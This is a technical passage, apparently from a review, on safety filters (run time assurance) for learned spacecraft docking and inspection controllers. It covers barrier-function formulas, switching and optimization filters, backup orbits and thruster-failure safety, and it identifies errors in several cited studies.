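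Other values leave a much smaller margin. The 2024 study by Dunlap and colleagues uses a slope of 7.5n and a top speed of 5 m/s. The left side then comes to 0.080 m/s², or 97% of the available acceleration.

An earlier proof, in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), has a gap. It uses a speed limit with a slope of 4n at distances of up to 10 km, which requires an acceleration of 0.286 m/s². The proof compares this acceleration with the 1 N thrust without dividing the thrust by the deputy's mass. A 12 kg deputy can accelerate at only 0.083 m/s², so the proof holds only out to about 2.9 km. The limit may still be enforceable beyond that, because the proof assumes a speed of 41 m/s at 10 km, while the study's other rules cap the speed along each axis at 10 m/s.

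### A legal approach that counts as a crash

In the 2022 docking study, a deputy can obey the filter's speed limit and still crash by the task's definition. The task counts any speed above 0.2 m/s within 20 m of the chief as a crash, but the filter's limit is 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance from the chief's centre, which is 0.241 m/s at 20 m.

Full braking would remove this small excess in half a second, over about 11 cm. But the filter does not require this braking, and the policy has to learn it from the reward. Some crashes in that study may therefore have happened while the filter was working as designed, so the study's success rates do not directly measure whether the filter enforced its limits. In the 2024 docking task, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s at the docking radius, which removes the mismatch.

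### The Sun, the outer boundary and the top speed

Pointing a camera straight at the Sun can blind it. In the 2023 study, the deputy's camera always points at the chief, so its direction depends only on the deputy's position. It points at the Sun when the chief is directly between the deputy and the Sun. To keep the Sun out of the camera's 60° field of view, the deputy must stay out of a cone that starts at the chief, opens away from the Sun and extends 30° to each side of its axis.

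The cone covers only about 7% of the directions around the chief, and from inside it the deputy would mostly see the chief's dark side. Avoiding the cone therefore has little effect on an inspection. The safe version is another braking formula, based on the distance to the nearest point on the cone and the deputy's speed toward that point.

The cone rotates with the Sun. At 100 m its surface can move at 0.1 m/s, so a deputy at rest may have to move out of its way. The printed formula rotates the cone opposite to the Sun's motion in the same study. Reusing the formula without reversing the sign could make the closing speed wrong by as much as 0.2 m/s at 100 m.

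The outer boundary keeps the deputy on its task and within the range where the linear equations of motion are accurate. Its formula is the braking rule turned around:

```
h = sqrt( 2 a_max (r_max - distance) ) - v_r  ≥  0
```

With a boundary at 1,000 m, a deputy moving outward at 1 m/s has to start braking 6.4 m before it.

The top-speed rules limit the velocity along each axis separately. For the x axis, the rule is v_max² − x'² ≥ 0, which covers both directions of travel because the velocity is squared. The 2021 study derives the limit from the time the deputy would need to stop. At full thrust, stopping takes 12 s from 1 m/s, 60 s from 5 m/s and 120 s from 10 m/s. With the 2023 values, counteracting natural motion to hold the deputy at its top speed takes at most 0.005 m/s² of acceleration, so the thrusters can easily enforce these rules.

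These checks test each rule separately. Two rules that are each enforceable on their own can still require opposite thrusts at the same moment, which is one reason some filters include slack variables.

The deputy must also be able to drift clear of the chief if its thrusters fail, a rule that the filter checks by predicting the path without thrust. AFRL's rules do not include an approach corridor like the one at the space station. Meinert and colleagues, who base their limits on ESA's guidelines for operations at close range, show how to write one:

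```
h = d · r  -  |r| cos ψ  ≥  0
```

Here r is the position of the approaching spacecraft, d is a unit vector along the middle of the corridor, and ψ is the largest allowed angle from that line. The dot product of r and d gives the distance along the corridor's axis, which becomes too small when the spacecraft strays to the side.

### The fuel budget

The fuel rule limits delta-v, which the 2023 study calculates by adding up the thrust along all three axes over time:

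```
delta-v = sum over time of ( |Fx| + |Fy| + |Fz| ) / m × time step  ≤  20 m/s
```

Full thrust along one axis would use up the budget in four minutes. The formula adds the axes separately because each thruster burns its own fuel. A diagonal burn that changes the deputy's velocity by 1 m/s can therefore count as up to 1.73 m/s.

The researchers leave the fuel budget out of the safe set because a hard stop on fuel could prevent the filter from firing the thrusters to avoid a collision. Instead, they enforce the budget by moving the deputy to a parking orbit before the fuel runs out.

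### Rules that commands affect only indirectly

Each h serves as a control barrier function. The filter limits how fast h can fall, so that h never drops below zero. This works only if the command immediately affects the rate of change of h, and for some rules it does not.

The plain collision rule uses distance minus R, whose rate of change is the radial velocity. Thrust cannot change that velocity instantly. It directly affects only the next derivative, the acceleration. The rule therefore has relative degree two, meaning that it takes two differentiations for thrust to appear. The braking formula already contains velocity, so its relative degree is one and the filter can use it directly.

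A higher-order barrier function is a more general solution. It combines the margin with its own rate of change to make a new function, and repeats the step if necessary. For the collision rule, the simplest version is

```
Ψ0 = distance - R
Ψ1 = v_r + k (distance - R)  ≥  0
```

The deputy may then close at no more than k times the remaining distance, where k is a constant the designer chooses. If k is too large, following the rule requires harder braking than the thrusters can provide. With k = 0.04 per second, for example, a deputy at 50 m could close at 1.6 m/s, but one at 11 m could close at 0.04 m/s, a tenth of what the braking formula allows. AFRL uses the braking formula for distances and higher-order functions mainly for rules about the deputy's orientation.

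*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out these rules for a deputy that turns itself with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels inside the spacecraft. When a wheel speeds up, the spacecraft turns the other way.

| Rule | Plain formula | Relative degree | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sensor away from the Sun | angle to Sun − 30° − 10° buffer | 2 | at least 40° |
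| Keep the antenna towards the Earth | 90° − angle to Earth | 2 | at most 90° |
| Stay cool | maximum − temperature | 3 | 10 °C |
| Keep the battery charged | energy − minimum | 3 | 1 kJ |
| Turn slowly | maximum² − turning rate² | 1 | 1° per second |
| Limit wheel speed | maximum² − wheel speed² | 1 | 576 radians per second |

The study also limits angular acceleration to 2° per second squared. Acceleration is not part of the state, so it cannot have its own barrier function. The researchers instead tighten the limits on the commands. This lowers the maximum wheel acceleration from 181 radians per second squared to between about 19 and 48, depending on the axis.

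The printed turning limit of 1° per second is doubtful, because a run that the study presents as successful starts at 1.16° per second about one axis. Either the simulation used a higher limit or that run began outside the safe set.

Temperature has relative degree three because the wheels affect it in three steps. Torque changes the turning rate, the turning rate changes the orientation, and the orientation changes how much sunlight heats the surface. Temperature also changes slowly. In the study's model, an aluminium side facing the Sun and away from the Earth takes about 19 minutes to warm from 7 °C to 10 °C.

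McQuinn and colleagues shorten the chain by adding the surface's angles to the Sun and the Earth to the formula:

```
h = T_max - T - δ0 (90° - Sun angle) - δ1 (90° - Earth angle)
```

The angles are in radians, and each is zero when the surface directly faces the Sun or the Earth. The formula now depends on orientation as well as temperature, so its relative degree falls to two. With the constants from the 2024 inspection study, which uses the same formula, the extra terms lower the maximum temperature by less than 0.1 °C.

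The battery formula needs a similar term for a different reason. When the solar panels face away from the Sun, they produce no power, and a small turn does not change that. The filter therefore cannot use the rate of change of energy to choose which way to turn. Subtracting a small multiple of the angle to the Sun solves this, because any turn towards the Sun then increases h.

The simulated battery is tiny. In one run without a filter, it starts with 7.3 kJ (about two watt-hours) and falls below the 1 kJ limit after about 400 seconds, with the spacecraft using 15 W. The model also assumes that the Earth never blocks the Sun, although most satellites in low orbit spend part of each revolution in shadow. A real power rule would have to allow for those periods, when turning the panels does not help.

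### The same formulas with different numbers

The formulas have changed little between studies. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, reuse the ones for separation, outer boundary, speed limit and top speed to measure how fast a filter runs. The numbers in them vary much more:

| | Dunlap and colleagues, 2021 docking | Hamilton and colleagues, 2022 docking | Dunlap and colleagues, 2023 inspection | Dunlap and colleagues, 2024 inspection |
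|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of speed limit | 4n | 2n | 2n | 7.5n |
| Speed limit at 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| Shortest time from 100 m to 20 m | 188 s | 253 s | 253 s | 131 s |
| Top speed along each axis | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Distance at which the speed limit reaches that top speed | 2.4 km | 4.8 km | 390 m | 623 m |
| Collision distance in the filter | none | none | 10 m | 15 m |
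| Outer boundary in the filter | none | none | 1,000 m | 800 m |

Some of these limits have no effect in practice. In the 2022 docking task, an episode ends if the deputy goes more than 200 m from the chief, and at that distance the speed limit is 0.61 m/s. A deputy that obeys this limit never gets near the separate 10 m/s maximum, so a perfect record on the 10 m/s rule is not evidence that the filter can enforce it.

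The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has an example on an even larger scale, in which the deputy must stay at least 0.5 km from the chief in both the x and y directions. That requirement would rule out every starting position in the 2022 docking task and the 2024 inspection task.

These differences make it hard to compare safety records across studies. A deputy moving at 0.6 m/s at a distance of 100 m breaks the speed limit in the 2022 and 2023 studies but obeys it in the other two. A lower violation rate in the 2024 study could therefore come from a better policy or from a limit that is more than twice as high at that distance.

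## Choosing how the filter decides and how it steps in

A filter needs a way to recognise a safe state. It can use an explicit safe set, which engineers write down in advance, or an implicit one, which it works out during flight by simulating a backup controller. It also needs a response to an unsafe command. It can switch to the backup controller, or use optimization to find the nearest safe command. These choices combine into four filters, and the 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives an algorithm for each:

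| | Explicit safe set | Implicit safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Checks the formulas at the predicted next state, then passes the command or uses the backup | Simulates the backup from the predicted next state, then passes the command or uses the backup |
| Optimization | Finds the nearest command that keeps each formula from falling too fast | Simulates the backup from the current state, then finds the nearest command that keeps the whole simulated path safe |

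### Switching filters

An explicit switching filter predicts where the requested thrust would take the deputy by the next timestep and checks the formulas there:

```
next = state after one timestep of u_des
if h(next) ≥ 0 for every rule:   u_act = u_des
otherwise:                       u_act = u_b      (the backup's command)
```

This works if the backup controller can keep the deputy inside the safe set from any state in it, because then both branches lead to another safe state. The condition is stricter than control invariance, which requires only that some series of commands can keep the deputy there.

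Some designs skip the prediction and switch to the backup when h falls below a small buffer, ε. The tutorial prints this condition as h ≥ ε, but the inequality is reversed. A filter that used the printed condition would run the backup everywhere except near the boundary.

An implicit switching filter replaces the formulas with a simulation:

```
next = state after one timestep of u_des
path = states that follow from next under the backup, for T seconds
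if every state on path is allowable
   and the last one is in the backup set:   u_act = u_des
otherwise:                                  u_act = u_b
```

The filter can use the plain rules here, without the braking formulas, because the simulation already includes the thrusters' limits. The backup set is a small set of states that engineers know to be safe indefinitely, such as suitable parking orbits.

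Without the condition on the last state, the filter could miss a collision that happens just after the simulation ends. Suppose a 12 kg deputy is 70 m from the chief and closing at 10 m/s, and the filter simulates 5 s of braking at 1 N. At the end, the deputy is 21 m away, so it hasn't broken a collision rule, but it is moving at 9.6 m/s and will hit the chief about a second later.

A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, but is harder to find and prove safe. A longer simulation takes more computation and is more sensitive to errors in the model. The filter checks only a finite number of points along the path, so it does not prove that the deputy is safe between them.

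*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another drawback of relying on a backup. The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe, so it may step in even when the policy's own plan is safe. For example, a deputy 400 m from the chief and closing at 10 m/s needs 600 m to stop, but full sideways thrust would move it 67 m to one side before it reached the chief. If the backup can only brake in a straight line, a filter enforcing the collision rule has to step in more than 600 m from the chief, even if the policy is about to swerve.

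The gatekeeper method reduces this problem by simulating the policy for various lengths of time before the backup takes over. It leaves the policy in control if any of the resulting paths is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that it intervenes only in states where the simpler method, which tries just one timestep of the policy, would too. But the filter then has to simulate the policy as well as the spacecraft. For the inspection task, it must predict every observation the network would receive, including the number of points inspected so far.

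### Optimization filters

The usual optimization filter is the active set invariance filter (ASIF). It relies on Nagumo's condition, a mathematical result from 1942. If h is zero on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside, the deputy cannot leave as long as h is not falling at the boundary:

```
h' ≥ 0   whenever   h = 0
```

On its own this is of little practical use, because the boundary has no thickness. A deputy could be just inside it at one timestep and outside at the next. The filter therefore applies a related condition everywhere in the safe set, called a barrier constraint:

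```
h' + α(h) ≥ 0

h' = (change from natural motion) + (change from thrust)
```

Here α is the strengthening function. It is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows, so h may fall quickly when the deputy is far from the boundary but must stop falling at the boundary. The simplest choice is α(h) = k × h, where k is a constant. Then h can fall at a rate of at most k times its current value.

At each step the filter solves a small optimization problem:

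```
minimize     (Fx - Fx_des)² + (Fy - Fy_des)² + (Fz - Fz_des)²
subject to   h' + α(h) ≥ 0           for every rule
             -1 N ≤ Fx, Fy, Fz ≤ 1 N
```

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimizes a sum of squares under linear constraints. The constraints are linear because thrust enters the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations linearly. The problem has at most one solution, which standard software finds quickly if it exists. If the requested thrust already satisfies every constraint, it is the solution and passes through unchanged.

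The explicit version of this filter is the only one of the four that works without a backup controller, but the tutorial still recommends having one in case the program has no solution.

The implicit version simulates the backup from the current state and applies a barrier constraint to each point on the path, plus one that requires the path to end in the backup set. These constraints depend on how the current thrust would shift every later point, which the filter calculates with a sensitivity matrix. The matrix has 36 entries for a deputy with three position and three velocity values. In the tutorial's example of a spinning spacecraft, the filter simulates 3 s ahead in steps of 0.05 s, so a single limit on turning rate becomes 61 constraints.

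The calculation also requires a smooth backup controller, so if the controller jumps between full thrust and none, the designer has to replace the jump with a smooth curve. The filter sends the thrust that solves the quadratic program, and this thrust usually differs from the backup's command.

### One request through two filters

Suppose a deputy is 100 m from the chief along the y axis and closing at 0.38 m/s, and the policy requests 1 N towards the chief. With the values from Dunlap and colleagues' 2023 inspection study, the deputy has a mass of 12 kg and the speed limit at 100 m is 0.405 m/s, so the deputy is 0.025 m/s below the limit.

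One second of full thrust would add 0.083 m/s. A switching filter that looks one second ahead predicts a speed of 0.46 m/s, above the limit of 0.40 m/s, so it rejects the request and hands control to the backup.

If the backup brakes at full thrust, the deputy slows to 0.30 m/s after one second. The same request would now bring it back to 0.38 m/s, which is allowed, so the filter passes it. One second later, the filter rejects the request again. The thrusters keep alternating between full thrust inward and outward, which engineers call chattering. This continuous thrusting would use up the study's 20 m/s fuel budget in four minutes.

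An optimization filter calculates how much of the request it can allow:

```
h  = 0.4054 - 0.38            =  0.0254 m/s
h' = -2n × 0.38 - F/12        = -0.00078 - F/12

F ≤ 12 × (k × 0.0254 - 0.00078)

k = 1.0 per second:   F ≤ 0.30 N
k = 0.1 per second:   F ≤ 0.02 N
```

The term 2n × 0.38 accounts for the limit falling as the deputy approaches. If the policy had also commanded sideways thrust, the filter would have passed it unchanged, because at this moment only thrust along the direction of travel affects the deputy's speed.

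With k = 0.1, the deputy speeds up slightly, then brakes lightly to follow the falling limit inward. This uses about 0.15 m/s of delta-v over the same four minutes, excluding any correction for sideways drift.

### How early the filter acts

In this example, changing one constant cuts the allowed thrust by a factor of 14, although the safety rule is the same. The effect is even clearer for a deputy that has barely started to move. The table gives the most thrust towards the chief that the filter allows at 100 m:

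| k (per second) | Closing at 0.38 m/s | Barely moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 N | 1 N (no reduction) |
| 0.1 | 0.02 N | 0.49 N |
| 0.01 | none; brakes with 0.006 N | 0.05 N |
| 0.001 | none; brakes with 0.009 N | 0.005 N |

With k = 0.1, the filter halves a full-thrust request even when the deputy is almost at rest. With k = 0.001, it brakes any deputy coasting straight inward at more than 0.13 m/s, which is less than a third of the speed limit.

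In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) used similarly small values in a simulation of five deputies inspecting a chief. Their strengthening functions had linear coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1, plus a cubic term that allows more thrust when the margin is large but has almost no effect near the boundary.

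A large k is risky because the barrier constraint relies on the filter being able to correct the thrust continuously, but in practice the thrust stays fixed until the next timestep. Commands in the inspection task are 10 s apart, and holding 0.30 N for that long would speed the deputy up from 0.38 to 0.63 m/s, far above the limit. As a rough guide, k should be no larger than one divided by the timestep, or 1.0 for one-second steps and 0.1 for ten-second steps.

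Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this problem by writing the constraint directly in timesteps:

```
h(next) ≥ (1 - s) × h(now),     0 < s ≤ 1
```

When s is 1, the filter only prevents the deputy from leaving the safe set at the next step, as an explicit switching filter does. As s approaches zero, the filter acts earlier and more gently. The researchers recommend small values for systems with slow actuators or noisy measurements. Their method assumes that the safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two states in the set stays inside it. The positions outside a sphere around the chief do not form a convex set, so the method cannot directly handle the collision rule.

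Acting late can also be a deliberate choice. In a 1995 study, before the F-16's ground collision system entered service, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should act only when less than 1.5 s remains before recovery becomes impossible. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A policy cannot turn its filter off, but an overcautious filter can still keep it from finishing its task. The choice of k also affects how often the filter intervenes and what a policy learns in training.

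### The four filters compared on docking

In their 2021 comparison, Dunlap and colleagues tested all four filters on the same docking approach, using a conventional controller instead of a neural network. The deputy started 9.85 km from the chief, and the filters ran once per second. The implicit filters simulated the backup for 5 s. The filters enforced only the distance-dependent speed limit and a cap of 10 m/s along each axis.

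These rules suit a short simulation. Full braking removes only 0.42 m/s in 5 s, but a deputy within its speed limit needs only light braking to stay there. A collision rule would need a much longer simulation, because stopping from 10 m/s takes two minutes. The comparison therefore shows that all four methods can enforce speed rules on this model, but it does not test the harder task of using the backup to avoid an object.

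The switching filters chattered near the boundary, as in the worked example above. The study also compared computing times, which depend mainly on how much work each algorithm does per step. An explicit switching filter only predicts one state and evaluates the formulas. An implicit optimization filter simulates a path, calculates its sensitivities and solves a quadratic program with constraints for every point on the path.

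The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues includes a similar comparison on a simpler problem, a vehicle accelerating in a straight line towards a wall. The two switching filters behaved almost identically, and so did the two optimization filters. The implicit filters, which use simulation, therefore found nearly the same boundary as the explicit filters, which use a formula. The optimization filters kept the vehicle slightly further from the boundary because of the strengthening function.

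If the backup is good, the choice between explicit and implicit therefore mostly affects how much work the designer and the onboard computer must do. In the wall problem the backup is ideal, because nothing stops the vehicle in a shorter distance than full braking. The choice between switching and optimization has more effect on how the vehicle moves.

### Software that computes the derivatives

An optimization filter needs the derivative of every safety formula with respect to every part of the state. Deriving these by hand is slow and error-prone, especially for higher-order barrier functions and implicit filters. AFRL's Safe Autonomy Run Time Assurance Framework, which Ravaioli and colleagues released as open-source Python code, computes them automatically. It uses JAX, a Google library that calculates exact derivatives of a program at a given point and compiles the code to run quickly.

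For an explicit optimization filter, the user supplies four things:

- the limits of the thrusters
- the equations of motion, with the effect of thrust separate from natural motion
- a safe formula h for each rule
- a strengthening function for each rule

With a backup controller, the same parts can form any of the four filters. The framework can also run several filters in sequence. Each one checks the output of the previous one, so the most important filter goes last.

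In the simulation with five deputies, each deputy had its own filter enforcing ten constraints, so every step required 50 sets of derivatives. The primary controller was deliberately aggressive, but the filters kept every deputy within all the limits for 2,000 s. An average run took 1.43 s on a laptop processor, or about 0.14 ms for each of its 10,000 filter decisions, including the rest of the simulation's computation. Spacecraft processors are slower, but most of the filters that Dunlap and colleagues timed on them in 2024 still ran in well under a second.

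The framework does not prove that the formulas are correct. If the user supplies a plain distance rule instead of a safe one, JAX will still differentiate it. In a second simulation, Ravaioli and colleagues enforced the plain collision rule through a higher-order barrier function, and the deputies stayed clear of the chief. They note that this approach does not guarantee control invariance and depends on a suitable strengthening function.

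### What speaks for each type in practice

The main advantage of switching is that it is simple to verify. Engineers can test a few fixed manoeuvres thoroughly in advance, and operators can learn what to expect. The F-16 system always uses the same recovery, which pilots also learn in training. According to the tutorial, this familiarity helped them trust the system. The first standard for RTA in uncrewed aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, was based on switching, and a later version allowed for other kinds of filter.

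Designers can reduce chattering by latching the filter, so that the backup stays in control until a release condition is met. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. But latching lengthens each interruption, which leaves a deputy with less of its limited time to photograph a sunlit surface.

Switching also works for rules that do not fit a barrier function. Fuel use is the main example, because no thrust can restore fuel the deputy has used. AFRL's STARS programme therefore combined the two approaches. Hobbs and colleagues describe an optimization filter for most of the 14 constraints and a switching filter for those, such as fuel use, that barrier functions cannot express.

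Optimization-based filters make small corrections while the policy keeps working, and they can handle many rules at once, which has made them popular for spacecraft. To capture a tumbling satellite, Meinert and colleagues use separate quadratic programs for the spacecraft's position, its orientation and its robotic arm. Each filter treats the safe commands from the previous one as known inputs, which keeps every problem small. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) pairs a learned controller for close-range spacecraft operations with an optimization filter, and reports tests in simulation and on hardware in real time.

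But making the smallest correction at each moment does not always produce a good path. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can keep a system safe and still create resting points that the original controller did not have. For example, if the policy steers straight for a point on the far side of the chief, the filter may stop the deputy at the edge of the forbidden zone, where the nearest safe command is to stay still. A small disturbance will free the deputy if the resting point is unstable, but some resting points are stable and can trap it. A switching filter can also get stuck if the policy repeats the same command each time the backup returns control.

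Optimization filters can also chatter, although the tutorial lists smooth output as one of their advantages. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which develops a switching approach, warns that small changes in the state near the boundary can turn constraints on and off repeatedly. It adds that the optimization may have no solution when rules conflict, and that its worst-case computing time is hard to bound if commands affect the system nonlinearly. Thrust enters the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations linearly, so that last concern does not apply to them, but a quadratic program still needs a tested time limit and a plan for when it fails. Wabersich and colleagues show that a filter can run very quickly, with theirs taking at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available per step on an electric motor drive.

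An explicit safe set suits the basic inspection and docking rules because simple formulas already describe it and it requires little onboard computation. An implicit set is more useful when the rules or dynamics are too complicated for such formulas or change during the mission. For example, if the deputy becomes lighter as it burns fuel, engineers can update the mass in the simulation without deriving a new safe set.

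## Giving the spacecraft a safe fallback

A switching filter works only if its backup controller can keep the deputy safe starting from any state in which it might have to take over. A self-driving car can pull over and stop, and it then needs no further control. The deputy cannot do the same, because a spacecraft at rest relative to the chief usually starts to drift.

### Why stopping is not enough

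Without thrust, a deputy at rest above the chief drifts away, and one at rest to the side drifts into it. The deputy can hold its position by thrusting until its fuel runs out. At 100 m above the chief, it has to cancel an acceleration of 0.00032 m/s², which takes 1.9 m/s of delta-v per orbit. At that rate, the 20 m/s budget in the 2023 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues would last less than 18 hours.

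The backup therefore has to bring the deputy to a path on which it can coast safely for as long as necessary. The deputy must get there without breaking a limit on the way, using only its remaining thrust and fuel.

### Closed natural motion orbits

The exact solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations contains one term that keeps growing, −3(2n x0 + y0')t, which carries the deputy along the y axis. It disappears if y0' = −2n x0. The motion that remains in the orbital plane is

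```
x(t) = x0 cos nt + (x0'/n) sin nt
y(t) = (y0 - 2x0'/n)  -  2 x0 sin nt  +  (2x0'/n) cos nt
```

The first bracket in the second line is the centre of the path. For the deputy to circle the chief and not a point ahead of or behind it, this bracket must also be zero. A closed natural motion orbit around the chief therefore requires two conditions:

```
y' = -2n x
x' =  n y / 2
```

The path is an ellipse, twice as long as it is high. Starting 100 m above the chief with a y velocity of −0.205 m/s, the deputy goes round like this:

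| Time | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m above | 0.205 m/s backward |
| 25 minutes | 200 m behind | 0.103 m/s downward |
| 51 minutes | 100 m below | 0.205 m/s forward |
| 76 minutes | 200 m ahead | 0.103 m/s upward |

Any sideways motion has the same period, so the path still closes.

The 2023 paper gives the second condition with a minus sign where it introduces these orbits, and with a plus sign in its backup controller. The plus sign is correct. With a minus sign, the path would still close, but its centre would be twice as far along the y axis as the deputy's starting point. A deputy that started 87 m above and 100 m ahead of the chief would collide with it 17 minutes later.

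These ellipses prevent a collision only if they are big enough, although Hobbs and colleagues describe them as safe parking orbits on which the deputy will never collide with the chief. A deputy 15 m ahead of the chief would enter an orbit that passes 7.5 m above and below the chief, inside the 2023 study's collision distance of 10 m. A deputy at rest 100 m to the side meets both conditions, since x and y are zero, but its path is a straight line through the chief. Requiring x² + (y/2)² to be more than 10² would exclude both cases. This quantity stays constant around the orbit, so the backup would need to check it only once.

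### Steering onto the nearest orbit

Dunlap and colleagues use a backup tracking controller based on a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that balances tracking error against thrust. At each moment, the controller calculates the x and y velocities needed for a closed orbit through the deputy's current position, and thrusts to match them. It does not adjust the sideways velocity. A second term corrects errors that build up over time. An ordinary LQR would not work for a target that keeps moving, because it steers towards a fixed point.

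The correction is usually small. In the worst case at 100 m above the chief, the deputy is moving forward at the speed limit of 0.405 m/s when it should be moving backward at 0.205 m/s. Changing its velocity by 0.61 m/s takes about seven seconds at full thrust.

The researchers tested this controller only in simulation. They did not prove that it reaches a closed orbit from every allowed state, or that the deputy stays clear of the chief on the way. The target velocities also set no minimum size for the ellipse. Mote, Hays and colleagues had already based collision avoidance manoeuvres on natural motion in *Natural Motion-based Trajectories for Automatic Spacecraft Collision Avoidance During Proximity Operations* (2021).

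*Constrained Spacecraft Relative Motion Planning Exploiting Periodic Natural Motion Trajectories and Invariance* (Frey, Petersen and Leve, 2017) provides a stronger guarantee. It builds a network of closed orbits and surrounds each one with a tube of safe states. The tubes are positively invariant, meaning that a deputy inside one stays inside it under that orbit's controller. The network connects two orbits if their tubes satisfy conditions which guarantee that the deputy can transfer between them without exceeding its thrusters' limits or hitting an obstacle. A graph search then finds a route through the network. The paper uses this method for planning, but a backup controller could use the same tubes to determine which orbits the deputy can safely reach.

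A backup that can bring the deputy to safety from more states also lets the policy act more freely. In *SafeSpace* (2026), a simulated spacecraft had to follow an elliptical orbit near an asteroid while avoiding a debris field. All four filters tested kept the spacecraft within its limits. The filter that combined several safe sets and several backup controllers followed the planned orbit most closely, while one that used a single safe set without a backup could not get near that orbit.

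### Passive safety

A backup controller is no help if the thrusters are dead. For that case AFRL has the passive safety rule, which requires the deputy to drift clear of the chief. The filter finds the closest point on the thrust-free path:

```
smallest distance to the chief in the next T seconds, with no thrust  -  10 m  ≥  0
```

If T were infinite, this rule would be control invariant by itself. A deputy that satisfied it could switch off its thrusters and continue to satisfy it, because the filter would already have checked the rest of its path. With a finite T, a coasting deputy could stop satisfying the rule, because each second of coasting adds a new second to the end of the window, and that second may contain a collision.

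Dunlap and colleagues set T to 500 s, only about 8% of an orbit, in both the 2023 study and the 2024 inspection study. That is ample warning if the thrusters work, since stopping from 1 m/s takes 12 s. If they have failed, the rule ensures only that the deputy will not hit the chief in the next 500 s.

Other checks cover a longer period. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) counts a finished inspection as a failure if the deputy, without thrust, would hit the chief within one revolution. In the 2024 inspection study, the training reward adds 1 for a finished inspection if the thrust-free path stays clear for two days, about 28 revolutions, and subtracts 1 if it does not.

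The choice of horizon makes a large difference. These examples use the exact solution and a collision distance of 10 m:

| Deputy when its thrusters fail | Reaches 10 m after | 500 s check | One-revolution check | Two-day check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m to the side, closing at 0.2 m/s | 3 minutes | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 100 m to the side, at rest | 24 minutes | passes | rejects | rejects |
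| 100 m ahead, moving away at 1 mm/s | 8 hours | passes | passes | rejects |
| 100 m above, on a closed orbit | never | passes | passes | passes |

The third deputy's slight forward speed puts it on a larger, slower orbit, so it drifts back towards the chief by about 18 m per revolution.

In the 2024 inspection study, policies trained without a filter broke the 500 s rule in about 1% of timesteps, and those trained with one never broke it. Dunlap and colleagues do not report the two-day results separately, but the total rewards are a good indication. Typical episodes scored more than 2, while an inspection of typical length could score only about 1.4 without the bonus, so most inspections must have ended on a path that was clear for two days. This applies only to the final state, since nothing checked that far ahead during the inspection.

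A longer horizon makes the prediction less reliable. An error of 1 mm/s in the deputy's estimated speed along the orbit shifts its predicted position by about half a kilometre after two days. A check over one or a few revolutions would catch the slow sideways collision that the 500 s check misses, without needing such a precise estimate.

### When only some thrusters fail

Passive safety cannot last until the end of a docking. A deputy 20 m from the chief and closing at 0.24 m/s will be within 10 m in about 42 s unless it brakes. Close to the chief, designers therefore use active abort safety, which requires the deputy to be able to escape with whatever thrusters still work. Barbee and Pavone helped develop a planner that applies a simple version of this idea by considering only states from which a single burn could take the spacecraft to safety.

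Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2020), in *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous in case of Partial Thrust Failure*, calculate in advance which states to avoid. They start with a box extending 20 m from the chief in each direction and work backwards:

1. Find the states from which every command available after the failure puts the deputy in the box at the next timestep.
2. Find the states from which every such command leads to a state found in step 1, and repeat for a quarter of a revolution.
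3. Combine all these states into one unsafe region, and keep the deputy out of it during the approach.

In one simulation, a controller that avoided only the box lost one of its eight thrusters and could not avoid a collision. A controller that avoided the whole unsafe region escaped after the same failure. In a harder test with only one working thruster, the deputy escaped from every tested starting point outside the region and from none inside it.

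The paper also claims to prove that an escape exists from every state outside the region, but the proof has a gap. Suppose a deputy is 200 m from the chief and closing at 1.5 m/s, and its last working thruster can only brake it, at 0.005 m/s². Ignoring natural motion, it needs 225 m to stop, so it cannot avoid entering the box. If it coasts, it is in the box from 120 to 147 s later. If it brakes, it arrives after 166 s. There is no single moment when it would be in the box regardless of its commands, so the calculation leaves the starting state out of the region. Working backwards at each step from all the unsafe states found so far, instead of only the latest group, would close the gap. The gap does not affect total thruster failure, because then there are no commands to choose from.

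The team extended the method in *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptic Orbits* (2022) and simulated a four-tonne spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. Far from the station, the spacecraft must be passively safe for three revolutions, first with respect to the station's approach ellipsoid and then its keep-out sphere. Near the station, it must instead be actively safe against all 255 combinations of failed thrusters over a quarter of a revolution.

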